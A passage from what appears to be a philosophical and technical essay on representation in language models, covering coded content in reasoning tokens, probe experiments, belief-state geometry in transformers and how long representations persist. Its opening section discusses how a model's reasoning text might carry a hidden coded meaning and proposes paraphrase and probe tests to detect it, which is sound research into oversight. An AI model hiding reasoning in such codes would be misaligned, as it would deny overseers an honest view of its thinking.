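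A token has two contents if the model treats it as standing for something other than its ordinary meaning. In Levy and colleagues' example, a function adds ten to every Catalan number, so it writes 15 for 5. Measuring information can't reveal the second content, because each number determines the other and the token therefore carries equal information about both. The token stands for 5 because the function subtracts ten before using the number.

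With filler dots, any content belongs to the vectors computed at the dots, not to the dots themselves. A single piece of reasoning could also mix several cases. For example, the numbers might have their usual meaning, while the word "wait" mainly makes the model more likely to check its work.

Changing numbers is the most direct experiment, and Zhu and colleagues' results with altered carries are consistent with a single content used in two ways. For reasoning in ordinary prose, researchers could have another model reword the text without changing its meaning, then let the first model continue. If accuracy does not drop, the ordinary meaning is probably enough. If it drops, the wording may contain a code, or the model may have trouble with an unfamiliar style. A useful control would use the same new style but change one intermediate result. If the model follows the changed result, it is still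 reading the text in the ordinary way.

As a further test, researchers could train a probe on the model's internal vectors to read numbers in users' questions, where the user's meaning is known, and then apply it to numbers in the model's own reasoning. In the lowest layers, the probe should output 15 wherever the token is "15", since the vector there comes mostly from the token itself. If it output 5 in higher layers, this would suggest that the model is using "15" as a code for 5. Changing the vector could show whether the model relies on that value.

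### Belief states in the technical sense

Some machine learning research uses the term "belief state" for something much narrower than a belief. Suppose a machine is always in one of three hidden states, and produces symbols whose probabilities depend on the state. An observer sees only the symbols. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far.

If b(i) is the current probability of state i, and P(x, j | i) is the chance that a machine in state i produces symbol x and moves to state j, the new probability of state j after seeing x is

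b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / Σᵢ Σₖ b(i) P(x, k | i).

Suppose, for simplicity, that the machine never changes state, and that each state produces its own letter 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two letters 10 per cent of the time. If the three states begin equally likely, their probabilities after an A are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If a B follows, they become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports an experiment with a three-state process called Mess3, in which the state does change. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences of symbols from this process. Using a linear projection, which combines the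 entries of a vector in fixed proportions, they turned the network's final residual vectors into a pattern that closely resembled the predicted fractal. Networks that predicted the symbols better also matched the fractal more closely.

This is good evidence that the vectors carry information about the hidden states in an easily readable form. The vectors must carry some of this information if the network predicts well, because the chances of the next symbol depend on the probabilities of the hidden states. To show that the network uses this information, researchers would have to move a vector from one point in the triangle to another and see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

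Even successful interventions wouldn't show that a model has beliefs in the philosophers' sense. Any program that tracks hidden states with this formula has a belief state, including one that estimates whether a machine part has worn out, but few people would conclude that such a program believes anything. On most accounts, a belief must also combine with other beliefs and goals to guide behaviour.

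The result doesn't rule out belief either. A person's belief that it will rain might depend on something like a probability distribution in the brain, and finding the distribution would not show that the person lacked the belief. The same could be true of a language model that met whatever other conditions belief requires.

The technical belief state also doesn't have to persist inside the network. The formula updates the previous distribution with each new symbol, as a recurrent network might. But a transformer's final residual vector never becomes a key or value, so the next position can't update it directly. The transformer has to compute the new distribution from the text, using lower-layer results from earlier positions.

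### How long a representation has to last

Neither Harding nor Yetman requires a representation to last for a minimum time. It has to be available when the system uses it, which may be only a fraction of a second after it forms. A thermostat that measures the temperature every minute and discards each reading after using it still represents the temperature when it turns on the heating.

The same applies to a language model that runs without a cache, since each recomputed vector is available when later positions use it. One can describe this as a single representation that lasts through the reply or as a new one that the network makes at each step, and the model's behaviour is the same under either description.

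Persistence matters when the information isn't available anywhere else. Once the software has deleted the block with the passcode, only cache entries computed before the deletion can represent the passcode, and only while the software keeps them.
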